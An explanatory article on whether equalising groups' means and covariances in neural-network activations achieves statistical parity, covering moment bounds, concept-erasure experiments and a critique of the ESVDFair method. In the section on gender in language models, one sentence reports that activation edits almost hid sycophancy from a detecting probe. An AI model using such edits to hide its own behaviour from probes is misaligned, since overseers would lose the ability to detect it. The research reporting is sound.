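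Limiting kurtosis does help when the selection threshold is far from the mean or exactly at it. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most 1% of a group scores more than 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the kurtosis limit lowers that distance to 3.88. When the threshold is at the mean, the limit reduces the largest possible share of a group above it from nearly 100% to about 85%. By symmetry, the smallest possible share is about 15%, so the gap in selection rates can still reach 69 percentage points.

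Groups that match exactly on several moments can also have very different selection rates. Suppose two thirds of a group score 0, a sixth score √3 and a sixth score −√3. The first five moments of these scores equal those of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but a threshold just above 0 selects 17% of this group and 50% of a normally distributed group. A similar distribution with 31 distinct scores matches the first 61 moments and still leaves a gap of 11 percentage points. Lindsay and Basak (2000) conclude in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* that a finite set of moments constrains the centre of a distribution very little and its tail much more. This matters because many decision thresholds lie near the centre.

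Distributions with very few distinct values are an exception. *Distributionally Robust Search* (2026) notes that if a distribution has ℓ possible values, its first 2ℓ moments determine it. Group A has two possible values, so any group with the same first four moments must also have half its members at +1 and half at −1. Matching those moments in group B would require moving some of its members between clusters, which would change some of the decisions about them.

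Matsui Smola and Smola prove a broader result that includes moments as one case. Many fairness criteria require some average to be equal in both groups. If the data can take infinitely many values, two groups can meet any finite list of such criteria and still have different distributions. They prove this by changing how common certain values are in one group while keeping every average on the list fixed.

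Two groups can have the same mean and variance on a single score but different selection rates, even when the score takes only four values. In one group, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. In the other, a third of members score 0, none score 1, half score 2 and a sixth score 3. Both groups have an average score of 1.5 and an average squared score of 3.5, so their variances are also equal. A threshold at 2 selects 50% of the first group and 67% of the second. Unlike the two-cluster example, this one does not depend on giving each group its own set of possible scores.

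The same construction works for the means and covariances of a whole layer, as long as the activations have a limited range but can take infinitely many values.

The theorem is about guaranteeing that two distributions are equal, but in practice a short list of criteria can remove most of a difference. Matsui Smola and Smola tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. After they accounted for the two most informative criteria, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure. But their method used a kernel to choose those criteria from the data, so the result does not show that means and covariances would work as well.

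### When scores are close to normal

Matching means and covariances may bring groups close to parity, because a score often adds up many weakly related activations, which tends to make it close to normal. As the previous section explained, equal means and variances are enough for full parity when scores are normal.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave an influential version of this argument in 1984. As *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) summarises it, if a large set of high-dimensional vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another, most weighted sums of their entries look normal, whatever the structure of the data. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that under weaker conditions, most weighted sums look like a mixture of normal distributions with the same mean but different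 variances.

Such mixtures would do little harm. Suppose one group's scores are normal with variance 1, and the other group's are an equal mixture of two normals with the same mean and variances of 0.2 and 1.8. Both groups then have an overall variance of 1, and the KS distance between them is only about 0.07. A threshold at the shared mean selects 50% of each group.

The weakness is the word "most". Suppose a layer has 1,000 units that are independent within each class, each with standard deviation 1, and the average activation of every unit is 0.316 higher for the "yes" class. If half of a group is in "yes", the correlation between any two units is only 0.024, and different people's activation vectors, measured from the group mean, are nearly at right angles to each other.

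When the units are added up with random weights of +1 and −1, the class differences mostly cancel. The class averages typically differ by about 10, against a standard deviation of about 32 within each class, so the score looks normally distributed. When every unit has a weight of +1, the averages differ by 316, or ten standard deviations, and the score splits into two clusters. Their width of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 28 points at the shared mean in the table above. Training favours weights like these because they separate the classes.

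Research on "Gaussian universality", which studies when a model trained on real data performs as it would on normally distributed data with the same means and covariances, reaches a similar limit. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) finds that even a small correlation between the task and the positions of the clusters can break the equivalence with a single normal distribution. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) proves an equivalence for clustered data, but with a mixture of normal distributions, one for each cluster.

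Even within a single class, a classifier's scores are normal only under certain conditions. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) studies linear classifiers on data built from independent factors, a few of which carry information about the class. When the number of dimensions and the number of training examples are both large, the scores within each class are normal exactly when the informative factors are normal. The other factors can have almost any distribution because their effects average out. In simulations with 200 dimensions and 600 training examples, the scores stayed normal when the uninformative factors were uniformly distributed, but not when the informative factor was.

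If these conditions hold and the scores within each class are normally distributed, each group's scores are a mixture of two normal distributions, weighted by the group's base rate. The table of cluster widths shows this case, and matching works well there when the classes overlap and badly when they are well separated.

### Bounds from smoothness

A guarantee is also possible if we assume that each group's distribution is smooth and spread out. Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, prove one for models trained on data from one source and used on data from another. They show that equal moments alone cannot guarantee a low error on the second source, then add assumptions under which they can. Their bounds limit the difference between whole distributions, so they also apply to two demographic groups.

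One bound uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose the two groups have equal moments, and let ε be the largest amount by which either group's entropy falls below the maximum possible for those moments. Then the total absolute difference between the groups' densities is at most √(8ε), and their selection rates at any threshold differ by at most half of that, or √(2ε).

The proof compares each group with the maximum-entropy distribution for its moments, which is the same for both groups because their moments are equal. Pinsker's inequality limits the total difference between each group and that distribution to √(2ε), so the two groups differ from each other by at most 2√(2ε) = √(8ε).

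The paper works with activations between 0 and 1, but the argument also holds for an unbounded score. The normal distribution then has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance, so ε measures how far the groups' distributions are from normal. The bound limits the gap to 10 points only if ε is at most 0.005, and it allows a gap of 100 points once ε reaches 0.5.

For clusters of width 0.5, the entropy shortfall is about 0.010 in group A and 0.015 in group B. The bound calculated from each group's own shortfall limits the gap to about 16 points, while the true maximum is 5. For clusters of width 0.1, the shortfalls are about 0.94 and 0.92, and the bound does not rule out any gap. The shortfall grows without limit as the clusters shrink to points.

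A further theorem by Zellinger and colleagues allows for small differences in the moments, but with two moments its simplest form applies only to the uniform distribution. This form limits how far the logarithm of the density may be from 0, and the limit, which grows with the number of moments, is zero for two. The theorem also uses the moments of each unit separately and assumes that the units are only loosely related, so it does not use the covariances between them. The longer *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) concludes that smoother distributions need fewer moments.

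The amount of data required is also far more than most fairness applications have. In a worked example by Zellinger and colleagues, with five units and five moments per unit, a guarantee that holds with 80% probability requires 6.3 billion samples from each source.

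## Whether a network can still recover the group

A deep network can still identify a person's group when the groups have equal means and covariances. In one set of experiments on image classes, some modern networks learned to tell the classes apart better after an edit equalised both. Statistical parity also doesn't require hiding the group, because a network can reach parity at its output while encoding the group very clearly in its activations.

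### The order in which networks learn moments

Deep networks use differences in means and covariances early in training and learn to use higher moments, such as skewness, later. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) described this pattern, known as the "distributional simplicity bias", in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks.

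Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained classifiers on real images and tested them throughout training on artificial ones. In one test, they used the affine map described earlier to give images of one class, such as airplanes, the mean and covariance of another, such as birds. A classifier that relied only on the mean and covariance would label the edited airplanes as birds. A classifier unaffected by the edit would assign the new class far less often than the 10% expected from random guessing. ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, assigned it to more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps.

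Another test used random images drawn from a normal distribution that matched only a class's mean and covariance. Partly trained networks classified many of these correctly too. Both effects faded with further training, and accuracy often fell below chance. The exceptions were very simple datasets such as MNIST, where the mean and covariance are enough to produce a recognisable handwritten digit.

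*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) later demonstrated the same order in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The reason is less certain. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often in the data, and that low-order statistics happen to describe those patterns well.

The order in which a network learns cues matters for fairness because matching the mean and covariance removes the cues it would find first but leaves those that a fully trained network has learned to use.

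### Training on images with equal moments

Quirke and Belrose reversed the design by editing the training images so that every class had the same mean and covariance, then measuring how hard the classes were to learn. They used CIFAR-10, CIFARNet (200,000 larger photographs in ten similar classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Their main edit, QLEACE, applies a separate affine map to each class.

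Quirke and Belrose measured difficulty by description length. They trained a network on larger and larger portions of the data, recorded its cross-entropy on validation images each time, and took the area under the resulting curve. A network that needs many examples before it predicts well has a large description length. They also recorded the final loss after training on all the data, and averaged their results over five random seeds.

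The table gives description lengths for CIFAR-10 images after standardising each pixel value. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and Swin V2 is a modern vision transformer.

| Network | Unedited | Equal means only | Equal means and covariances (QLEACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
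| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

Equal moments made learning much harder for the two simple networks, increasing their description lengths by more than half. ConvNeXt's description length fell by two thirds. Swin's rose, but the total does not show what happened during training.

In the first epochs (passes through the training data), QLEACE slowed both modern networks more than any other edit. After about 16 epochs their loss dropped sharply, and both finished with a lower loss than on unedited images, which Quirke and Belrose call "backfiring". Swin's total description length was still higher than on unedited data because its loss had stayed high for so long.

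Backfiring does not require a sophisticated architecture, since all the MLPs with two or three layers also backfired on CIFARNet. Swin and ConvNeXt were trained only on CIFAR-10, so it is unknown how often they would backfire on other data.

### How equalising moments can reveal the label

A network can still learn to tell the classes apart because each class has its own map. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the possible images fill a box with one dimension per pixel value. Each class's map stretches and tilts this box differently, and a network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes even though the images inside them have the same mean and covariance across classes.

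With the two tight clusters from the previous section, and groups of equal size, guessing A for anyone at 1 and B for anyone at 0 is right 65% of the time before the rescaling. Afterwards, A's members are at +1 and −1 and B's are at +2 and −0.5. The groups then have equal means and variances but no values in common, so a predictor can identify the group every time.

The polynomial theorems guarantee that no linear or quadratic predictor of the group can beat a constant guess on expected cross-entropy here. A cubic predictor can, because x(x + 0.75)(1.5 − x) is positive at both of A's values and negative at both of B's. A ReLU network with three hidden units can also separate the groups.

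These experiments used image classes instead of demographic groups as labels, and edited pixels instead of hidden activations. The networks were also trained directly on the label, whereas a lending network would use the group only where it helped to predict repayment. The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much group information a fairness method would leak. The same mechanism still applies to hidden activations, because a separate map for each group sends the zeros left by a ReLU to different values, as in the earlier example with one activation.

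### One map for everyone

Applying the same map to every image avoids this problem, because a transformation that does not use the label cannot add information about it. Quirke and Belrose built a variant that works this way, ALF-QLEACE. It first equalises the class means, then repeatedly removes the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average covariance.

Some differences in covariance remain unless the method discards many dimensions. Suppose the difference between two groups' covariance matrices has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, meaning that the first group varies more in p perpendicular directions and less in q others. A shared linear map that makes the covariances exactly equal can keep at most as many dimensions as the smaller of p and q, plus the number of zero eigenvalues. With 64 units, p = 40 and q = 24, the map can keep at most 24 dimensions.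 If one group varies more in every direction, the map can keep none.

ALF-QLEACE does not go nearly that far, and in most of the experiments it slowed learning less than equalising the means alone did, even though that is its first step. Removing directions with very different variances apparently made the images easier to learn from. Quirke and Belrose suspected that the edit partly normalised the data, but a test with standardised pixels gave ambiguous results.

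They also tried adjusting the pixels directly, using an optimiser that penalised both differences in class means and covariances and departures from the original images. This slowed learning in every architecture without backfiring. The edited images had almost the same mean and covariance across classes, yet a person can still easily recognise what they show. For the simple networks, the adjustment generally slowed learning less than QLEACE did.

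### Gender in language models

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran a closer test on a demographic attribute in *MANCE*. They took activations from the middle layer of each of 13 language models processing short biographies, and trained a small nonlinear network, or probe, to predict each person's gender from them. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.9% of the time.

After an edit that equalised the means for men and women, the probe's accuracy still averaged 74.3%. Avitan and colleagues then removed the two directions in which the covariances differed most, and the average fell to 68.7%. Results varied widely between models, from 56.2% for Gemma-2-9B to 81.5% for Mistral-7B. After the second edit, accuracy at predicting the person's profession was on average 1.6 percentage points below its original level.

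This matches only part of the covariance, since the layers have 896 to 5,376 dimensions. Avitan and colleagues report that removing more directions did not reduce leakage further and began to damage other information. This result does not show what would happen if the whole covariance matrices were equal.

Removing these second-moment differences was almost enough to hide sycophancy from a probe. After the same two edits, a probe trained to detect sycophancy instead of gender scored 56.3%, against 56.0% for a constant guess. Reducing gender detection to chance also required repeatedly training a nonlinear probe and moving the activations to defeat it. A larger or longer-trained probe might still recover more.

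### Parity at the output, the group inside

All these edits are meant to hide the group label. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues instead studied the effect of training for parity only in the final decisions. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male", and penalised the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

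Researchers tested 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, each with 12 penalty strengths. After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last hidden layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the classifier tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger, and this relationship was statistically significant in 62. For networks predicting "attractive", the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

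Encoding the group helps a network because the most accurate way to reach parity is often to use a different threshold for each group. In the loan example from the first section, approving 40 people from each group means using a lower threshold for the group with fewer qualified applicants. A network that does not receive the group as an input can do this only by inferring the group.

Lohaus and colleagues showed that this is close to what their networks did. They trained a separate network with two outputs, a score f for the target and an estimate g of the group, and combined them as f + a₁g + a₂. When g is near 0 or 1, the combination gives the two groups thresholds on f that differ by a₁. With suitable constants, it matched the decisions of a parity-trained network about as well as the same network did when retrained from a new random start.

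They then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other group. This changed up to 30% of the "attractive" decisions in the networks closest to parity, while retraining alone changed roughly 7%. Few decisions changed for "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the selection-rate gap only from 15 to 10 points.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that inferring race or sex and then shifting the threshold is likely to be unlawful in many settings, even when the aim is to reduce a disparity. Their argument concerns "disparate treatment", the US doctrine against treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

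They do not expect the same result from methods that remove group information from the representation, at least at the final hidden layer. If the group means at that layer were equal, their linear classifier could do no better than a constant guess. They leave open whether earlier layers would still encode the group.

### Sensitive information after mitigation

Methods that do target the representation often fail to remove group information from it. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models to compare seven variants of three mitigation methods with two ordinary networks. Two of the methods, Laftr and Cfair, train the representation against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from it. The third, Ffvae, is designed to separate sensitive information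 from other information.

One dataset consisted of handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the background colour was the sensitive attribute. Reddy and colleagues froze each trained model and trained a new classifier to recover the colour from its representation. With colours balanced across the digits, the new classifier was right 91% of the time for an ordinary MLP, and between 99% and 100% of the time for Laftr and Cfair, which used the same kind of encoder.

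The group was harder to recover on Adult, a census dataset used to predict high income, with age group as the sensitive attribute. With balanced training data, recovery accuracy was 66% for the ordinary network, 52% to 60% for Laftr and 54% for Cfair, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ffvae was the exception at 93%. Reddy and colleagues say age was easier to remove because it is only one of 112 input features, whereas the background colour covers most of an image.

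The researchers who ran the benchmark suspect that the methods they tested improved fairness mainly by balancing the groups in their loss functions, and much less by removing sensitive information. None of the methods matched covariances, so the benchmark does not show how well covariance matching would have worked.

### Recovering the group and treating it unequally

A selection-rate gap always makes the group partly recoverable. If two groups are the same size and their selection rates differ by g, then guessing the favoured group for everyone the network selects, and the other group for everyone else, is right for a share ½ + g/2 of people. So if no predictor can recover the group from the activations more than 54% of the time, no decision based on those activations can have a gap above 8 percentage points.

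The reverse does not hold. If the best predictor is right 98% of the time, the gap could be anything from 0 to 96 points, since the last layer may ignore the directions that encode the group. Reddy and colleagues' results for Cfair come close to both extremes. Recovery of the background colour was 100% whether the training colours were balanced or almost perfectly aligned with the digits. The smallest selection-rate gap was 2 points with balanced colours, but 91 points when blue backgrounds appeared on 1% of even digits and 99% of odd ones. (The benchmark reports the best run separately for each measure, so the recovery and parity figures may come from different models.)

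Some recovery is unavoidable if predictions are accurate and the groups have different base rates. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, separate what the outcome itself reveals about an attribute from what the activations reveal beyond it. They measure recovery by the chance that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. If the base rates are π₁ and π₀, ranking people by the true outcome alone gives

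π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + (π₁ − π₀)/2.

For base rates of 50% and 20%, predicting the group from the outcome alone scores 0.65. A probe that scores no higher may have picked up only the outcome, but a low overall score can also hide leakage among people with the same outcome. He and colleagues found such a case in hospital X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone scores about 0.89. After an edit that equalised the means, a probe without access to the diagnosis scored lower than that, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

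Equal means make some of this leakage necessary. Suppose a linear score is higher by d, on average, for people with a positive outcome than for those with a negative one, in both groups. If m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average scores among people with a negative outcome, the overall group averages are m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Setting these equal gives

m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

With base rates of 50% and 20% and d = 1, members of the first group score on average 0.3 lower than members of the second group with the same outcome. This difference follows from the equal means, so matching the covariances as well cannot remove it.

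He and colleagues instead equalise the group means among people with the same outcome. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost by equalising the overall means. They deliberately let the overall group means differ when base rates differ, so the method is not meant to achieve statistical parity.

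## Editing a trained network's weights to equalise the moments

The most direct test of moment matching is ESVDFair, an algorithm that Zuo and colleagues presented in May 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. ESVDFair takes a trained regression network and replaces one layer's weights to bring the two groups' means and covariances after that layer closer together. It then refits the last layer to recover accuracy. Computing the edit requires data with group labels, but the edited network runs without them because it applies the same weights to everyone.

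Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. In each term, v is an input direction, u is the output direction the matrix sends it to, and the singular value σ is how much the matrix stretches it. The directions v are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions u.

ESVDFair adapts an idea from *SVD-LLM* (2024), a method for compressing language models. To decide which parts of a weight matrix W to drop, *SVD-LLM* first multiplies W by a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, where each column of X is one input to the layer. Dropping singular values of WS then causes a total squared error in the layer's output equal to the sum of their squares. For ESVDFair, Zuo and colleagues instead build S from the difference between the groups, so that large singular values mark the parts of W that pass on large group differences.

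### A bound on the covariance gap

Let M be the first group's covariance minus the second's, both measured at the layer's input. Multiplying the inputs by W turns a covariance Σ into WΣWᵀ, so the difference after the layer is WMWᵀ. The squared Frobenius distance between the groups' covariances after the layer is ‖WMWᵀ‖², the sum of the squared entries of WMWᵀ.

Since M is symmetric, it equals QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds one eigenvalue λ for each. A positive eigenvalue means that the first group varies more along that direction, and a negative one means that the second group does. No real matrix S satisfies SSᵀ = M if M has a negative eigenvalue. Zuo and colleagues therefore replace every eigenvalue with its absolute value, which gives |M| = Q|Λ|Qᵀ, and set S = Q|Λ|^½, so that SSᵀ = |M|. They prove that

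‖WMWᵀ‖² ≤ ‖W|M|Wᵀ‖² = σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + … ,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of WS. The equality holds because W|M|Wᵀ is WS times its own transpose, so its eigenvalues are the squares σ², and the squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

To prove the inequality, let bₖ be W times the k-th column of Q. The squared norm of WMWᵀ is the sum of λₖλₗ(bₖ·bₗ)² over all k and l. Taking the absolute value of each term changes nothing where the two eigenvalues have the same sign, while each pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs adds 4|λₖλₗ|(bₖ·bₗ)² to the sum. The bound is therefore exact if one group varies at least as much as the other in every direction, or if W keeps the directions with positive eigenvalues perpendicular to those with negative ones.

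For example, suppose M is the diagonal matrix diag(3, 0) and W is the identity, so the layer passes on its two inputs unchanged. Then S is diag(√3, 0), the only nonzero singular value of WS is √3, and the bound is 9, which equals the true squared gap of 3².

The bound can also far exceed the true gap. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs, with variances 4 and 1 in the first group and 1 and 4 in the second, so M = diag(3, −3). If its single output adds the inputs, then W = [1 1], the output has variance 5 in both groups, and the true gap is 0. But |M| is diag(3, 3), the singular value of WS is √6, and the bound is 36. The two differences cancel in the sum, and taking absolute values removes the cancellation. ESVDFair would therefore shrink these weights even though they cause no difference in covariance.

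Groups A and B from the first section illustrate both possibilities. If a layer adds the two units, its output has variance 2 in A and 4 in B, and the bound equals the true squared gap of 4. If the layer passes on only one of the units, its output has the same variance in both groups, so the true squared gap is 0, but the bound is 1.

In a layer with hundreds of inputs, M is likely to have eigenvalues of both signs, since sampling noise alone would produce them. A layer with 256 inputs has 32,896 distinct covariance entries, more than the number of people in either training set that Zuo and colleagues used. Even if the groups' true covariances were identical, the estimated M would not be zero, and ESVDFair would treat the noise as a disparity.

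A more basic limitation is that, if M has no zero eigenvalue, the bound is zero only when W is zero. Reducing the bound to zero would therefore make the layer's output the same for everyone, even though nonzero weights such as [1 1] can equalise the covariances and still carry information.

### Shrinking the singular values under a budget

ESVDFair looks for new weights W′ that change the layer's outputs as little as possible while keeping the sum of fourth powers below a set limit. To make the problem easy to solve, Zuo and colleagues keep all the directions u and v and change only the singular values, so that W′ = (Σ σ′uvᵀ)S⁻¹. The total squared change in the layer's outputs is then the sum of k(σ′ − σ)² over the singular values, where each k is the squared output along the direction u, summed over everyone in the data and divided by σ². k is large where the layer's output is large relative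 to the group difference it passes on.

The best new values satisfy

k(σ′ − σ) + 2γσ′³ = 0,

where γ is one number shared by all the singular values. Raising γ shrinks them all, and the algorithm searches for the γ that just meets the budget. For any γ above 0, the equation has exactly one real solution, and it lies between 0 and σ. (The closed formula that the paper prints for this solution appears to lack a square on one of the k's, so it is safer to solve the equation numerically.)

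Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1, k is 1 for both, and the budget is about 1.22, down from an original total of 17. The solution is γ = 0.5, which lowers the singular values to 1 and 0.68. The larger value shrinks by half and the smaller by about a third, because the total sums fourth powers and the larger value contributes most of it.

When S is invertible, the edit has the same effect as leaving W unchanged and shrinking the layer's output along each direction u by the factor σ′/σ. ESVDFair therefore only shrinks these components of the output, some more than others, and does not rotate them.

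This limits what the edit can achieve. In their main experiment, Zuo and colleagues set the covariance budget to 1/150 of the original sum of fourth powers. In the example with M = diag(3, 0), this would reduce the singular value from 1.73 to 0.49 and the difference in variance from 3 to 0.24. But if the variances were originally 4 and 1, they would become 0.33 and 0.08, still a ratio of four to one. The edit helps only by making this component small relative to others that vary equally in both groups, and later layers can enlarge it again.

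The same example shows a problem with zero eigenvalues, which make S non-invertible. Zuo and colleagues substitute a pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only along the directions where it is not zero, so the new weights ignore every other direction. With M = diag(3, 0), ESVDFair would discard the second input, even though its variance is the same in both groups. Exact zeros are rare in estimated covariances, except for units whose activation is 0 for everyone, and discarding those units does no harm.

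### The means and the last layer

The step for the means works the same way. Let d be the difference between the groups' mean inputs, so that the difference after the layer is Wd. The matrix ddᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so Zuo and colleagues make it invertible by adding εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.00001. They choose a matrix Sₑ with SₑSₑᵀ = ddᵀ + εI. The squared difference in output means is then the sum of the squared singular values of WSₑ, minus ε times the sum of the squared weights. The absolute-value problem does not arise because ddᵀ has no negative eigenvalues.

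With a budget on the sum of squares, the solution is

σ′ = σk/(k + γ).

(In the main text, the denominator is k times γ, but the derivation in the appendix gives the sum.) One singular value is usually far larger than the rest, which are nonzero only because of ε. The mean step therefore mostly shrinks the layer's output along the line joining the two group means. Zuo and colleagues set this budget to 1/15 of the original sum, which reduces the distance between the means to about a quarter of its original value.

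ESVDFair applies the mean step last, to weights that the covariance step has already changed. Because the mean step only shrinks outputs, it cannot enlarge the covariance gap in absolute terms, but it can enlarge the gap relative to the rest of the layer's output. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated outputs. The first has variance 10 in both groups and carries the whole difference in means, and the second has variance 1 in one group and 2 in the other. If the groups are equal in size, the second output accounts for about 13% of the average within-group variance. After the mean step cuts the first output's variance to a fifteenth, the second accounts for about 69%.

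The final step refits the last layer to the true outcomes. The written algorithm uses ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution, but in the experiments Zuo and colleagues trained the last layer by gradient descent for 50 epochs. They argue that refitting is safe because the normality lemma applies to anything later layers compute. This is true if the edit closes both gaps completely, but if it only narrows them, refitting can widen the gap in the output again.

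For example, suppose the last layer adds two independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviation 1. The groups' means differ by 1 on the first number only, and the KS distance between the groups' scores is 0.28. Shrinking the first number to 26%, as a budget of 1/15 would, lowers the KS distance to 0.10. But if the outcome depends on both original numbers equally, least squares will give the first number a weight almost four times larger, and the KS distance will return to 0.28.

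If the network had no ReLU between the edited layer and the last one, refitting the last layer by least squares would always undo the edit, as long as every σ′ is above zero. The edit would then be an invertible linear change to the last layer's inputs, and least squares gives the same predictions before and after any such change. The network in the experiments does have a ReLU there, so the last layer can't undo the edit exactly. How much it undoes may also depend on how long it is trained, so the least-squares version could give different results from the 50 epochs that Zuo and colleagues tested.

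### Baselines that match the whole distribution

Zuo and colleagues compared ESVDFair with two methods that adjust a network's predictions without changing the network. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the most accurate adjustment that gives full statistical parity. This adjustment moves every group's predictions to the barycenter, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance, weighted by group size, to the groups' original distributions.

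For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂, a person in the first group whose original prediction is f receives p₁f + p₂t, where t is the prediction at the same rank in the second group. If predictions are normally distributed in each group, this gives the same result as the affine map described earlier. For other distributions, only the barycenter method matches the whole distribution.

The barycenter method also has a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the data or the network. The expected KS distance is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people from the smaller group in the sample used for the adjustment. For 10,000 people, this limit is 0.06. In tests on law-school records that compared white students with all others, Chzhen and colleagues reduced the KS distance to 0.01 or 0.02, from a starting value of 0.09 to 0.15 that depended on the original model. The mean squared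 error rose by 32% to 40%.

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) add privacy protection in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*. Their method sorts predictions into bins, adds random noise to the counts, computes a barycenter over the bins and moves people between bins to match it. Fewer bins make the result fairer but less accurate. With a single bin, everyone receives the same prediction, which satisfies the parity criterion exactly, but the mean squared error on law-school grades was 0.68.

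Both methods need to know each person's group at prediction time, but Zuo and colleagues ruled out using this information then. They therefore trained a model to guess the group and gave its guesses to the baselines. They used logistic regression for one dataset and a neural network for the other, where logistic regression failed to converge. When a guess is wrong, the person receives the correction meant for the other group. Xian and colleagues had warned that the fairness of a version without group labels would depend on the group predictor's accuracy, which Zuo and colleagues do not report.

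Zuo and colleagues left out a more natural comparison, the method in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024), which is designed for cases where nobody knows the group at prediction time. It uses the estimated probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single guess, so it accounts for uncertainty about the group, although the result still depends on accurate probabilities. The method chooses each prediction at random from a grid of values, with values close to the original prediction more likely, and applies a correction that depends on the group probabilities. A convex optimisation sets the corrections so that each value is about equally common in every group.

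### Results on two datasets

The network had four linear layers of 256 units, each followed by a ReLU, and a fifth linear layer with a single output. It never received the group as an input. Zuo and colleagues trained the network for 20 epochs, edited the fourth layer and refitted the fifth. They repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

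The Law School dataset has 22,407 student records. The network predicted undergraduate grades from sex, admission-test score, whether the student later passed the bar exam, and another model's prediction of that result. The groups were Black and white students. The version of COMPAS used here has 11,001 records of people convicted of crimes. The task was to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years, and the groups were African Americans and everyone else.

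| Method | Law School error | Law School KS | COMPAS error | COMPAS KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.055 | 0.376 | 0.185 | 0.256 |
| Chzhen and colleagues, guessed groups | 0.061 | 0.267 | 0.403 | 0.271 |
| Xian and colleagues, guessed groups | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.156 |
| ESVDFair | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.130 |

On Law School, ESVDFair reduced the KS distance by more than a third, but the mean squared error rose by 60%. Zuo and colleagues describe the trade-off as similar to that of the baselines. This is generous, because ESVDFair's KS distance was only 0.023 lower than the better baseline's, and each figure varied by about 0.04 across splits. Its error was 0.026 higher, and the errors varied by only 0.006 or 0.007.

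ESVDFair did better on COMPAS. It halved the KS distance while raising the error by 16%, and it beat both baselines on both measures. The comparison with the barycenter method is not very informative, because that method performed so badly there. If reoffending is coded as 0 or 1, as the task implies, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an error of 0.25 and a KS distance of 0. The barycenter method had an error of 0.403 and left the groups slightly further apart than before. The paper's formula for this baseline also omits the term p₁f. This may be only a printing mistake, since the formula as printed would probably have produced a much larger error on Law School than the reported 0.061.

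On COMPAS, the original network's error was at most 0.065 lower than that of the best constant prediction. ESVDFair raised the error by 0.029, so it lost at least 45% of the accuracy the network had gained over that constant.

### The effect of the covariance budget

Zuo and colleagues also varied the covariance budget on Law School while keeping the mean budget at 1/15. Each budget in the table is a fraction of the original sum of fourth powers.

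| Covariance budget | Error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.067 | 0.277 |
| 1/10 | 0.070 | 0.267 |
| 1/50 | 0.079 | 0.246 |
| 1/100 | 0.085 | 0.241 |
| 1/150 | 0.088 | 0.237 |

Tightening the budget from 1/5 to 1/150 lowered the KS distance by 0.04 and raised the error by 0.021. The drop in KS distance is about as large as its variation across splits. If that variation is a standard deviation over the 50 splits, the standard error of each average is only about 0.006. The splits share data, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the steady decline in KS distance is probably real.

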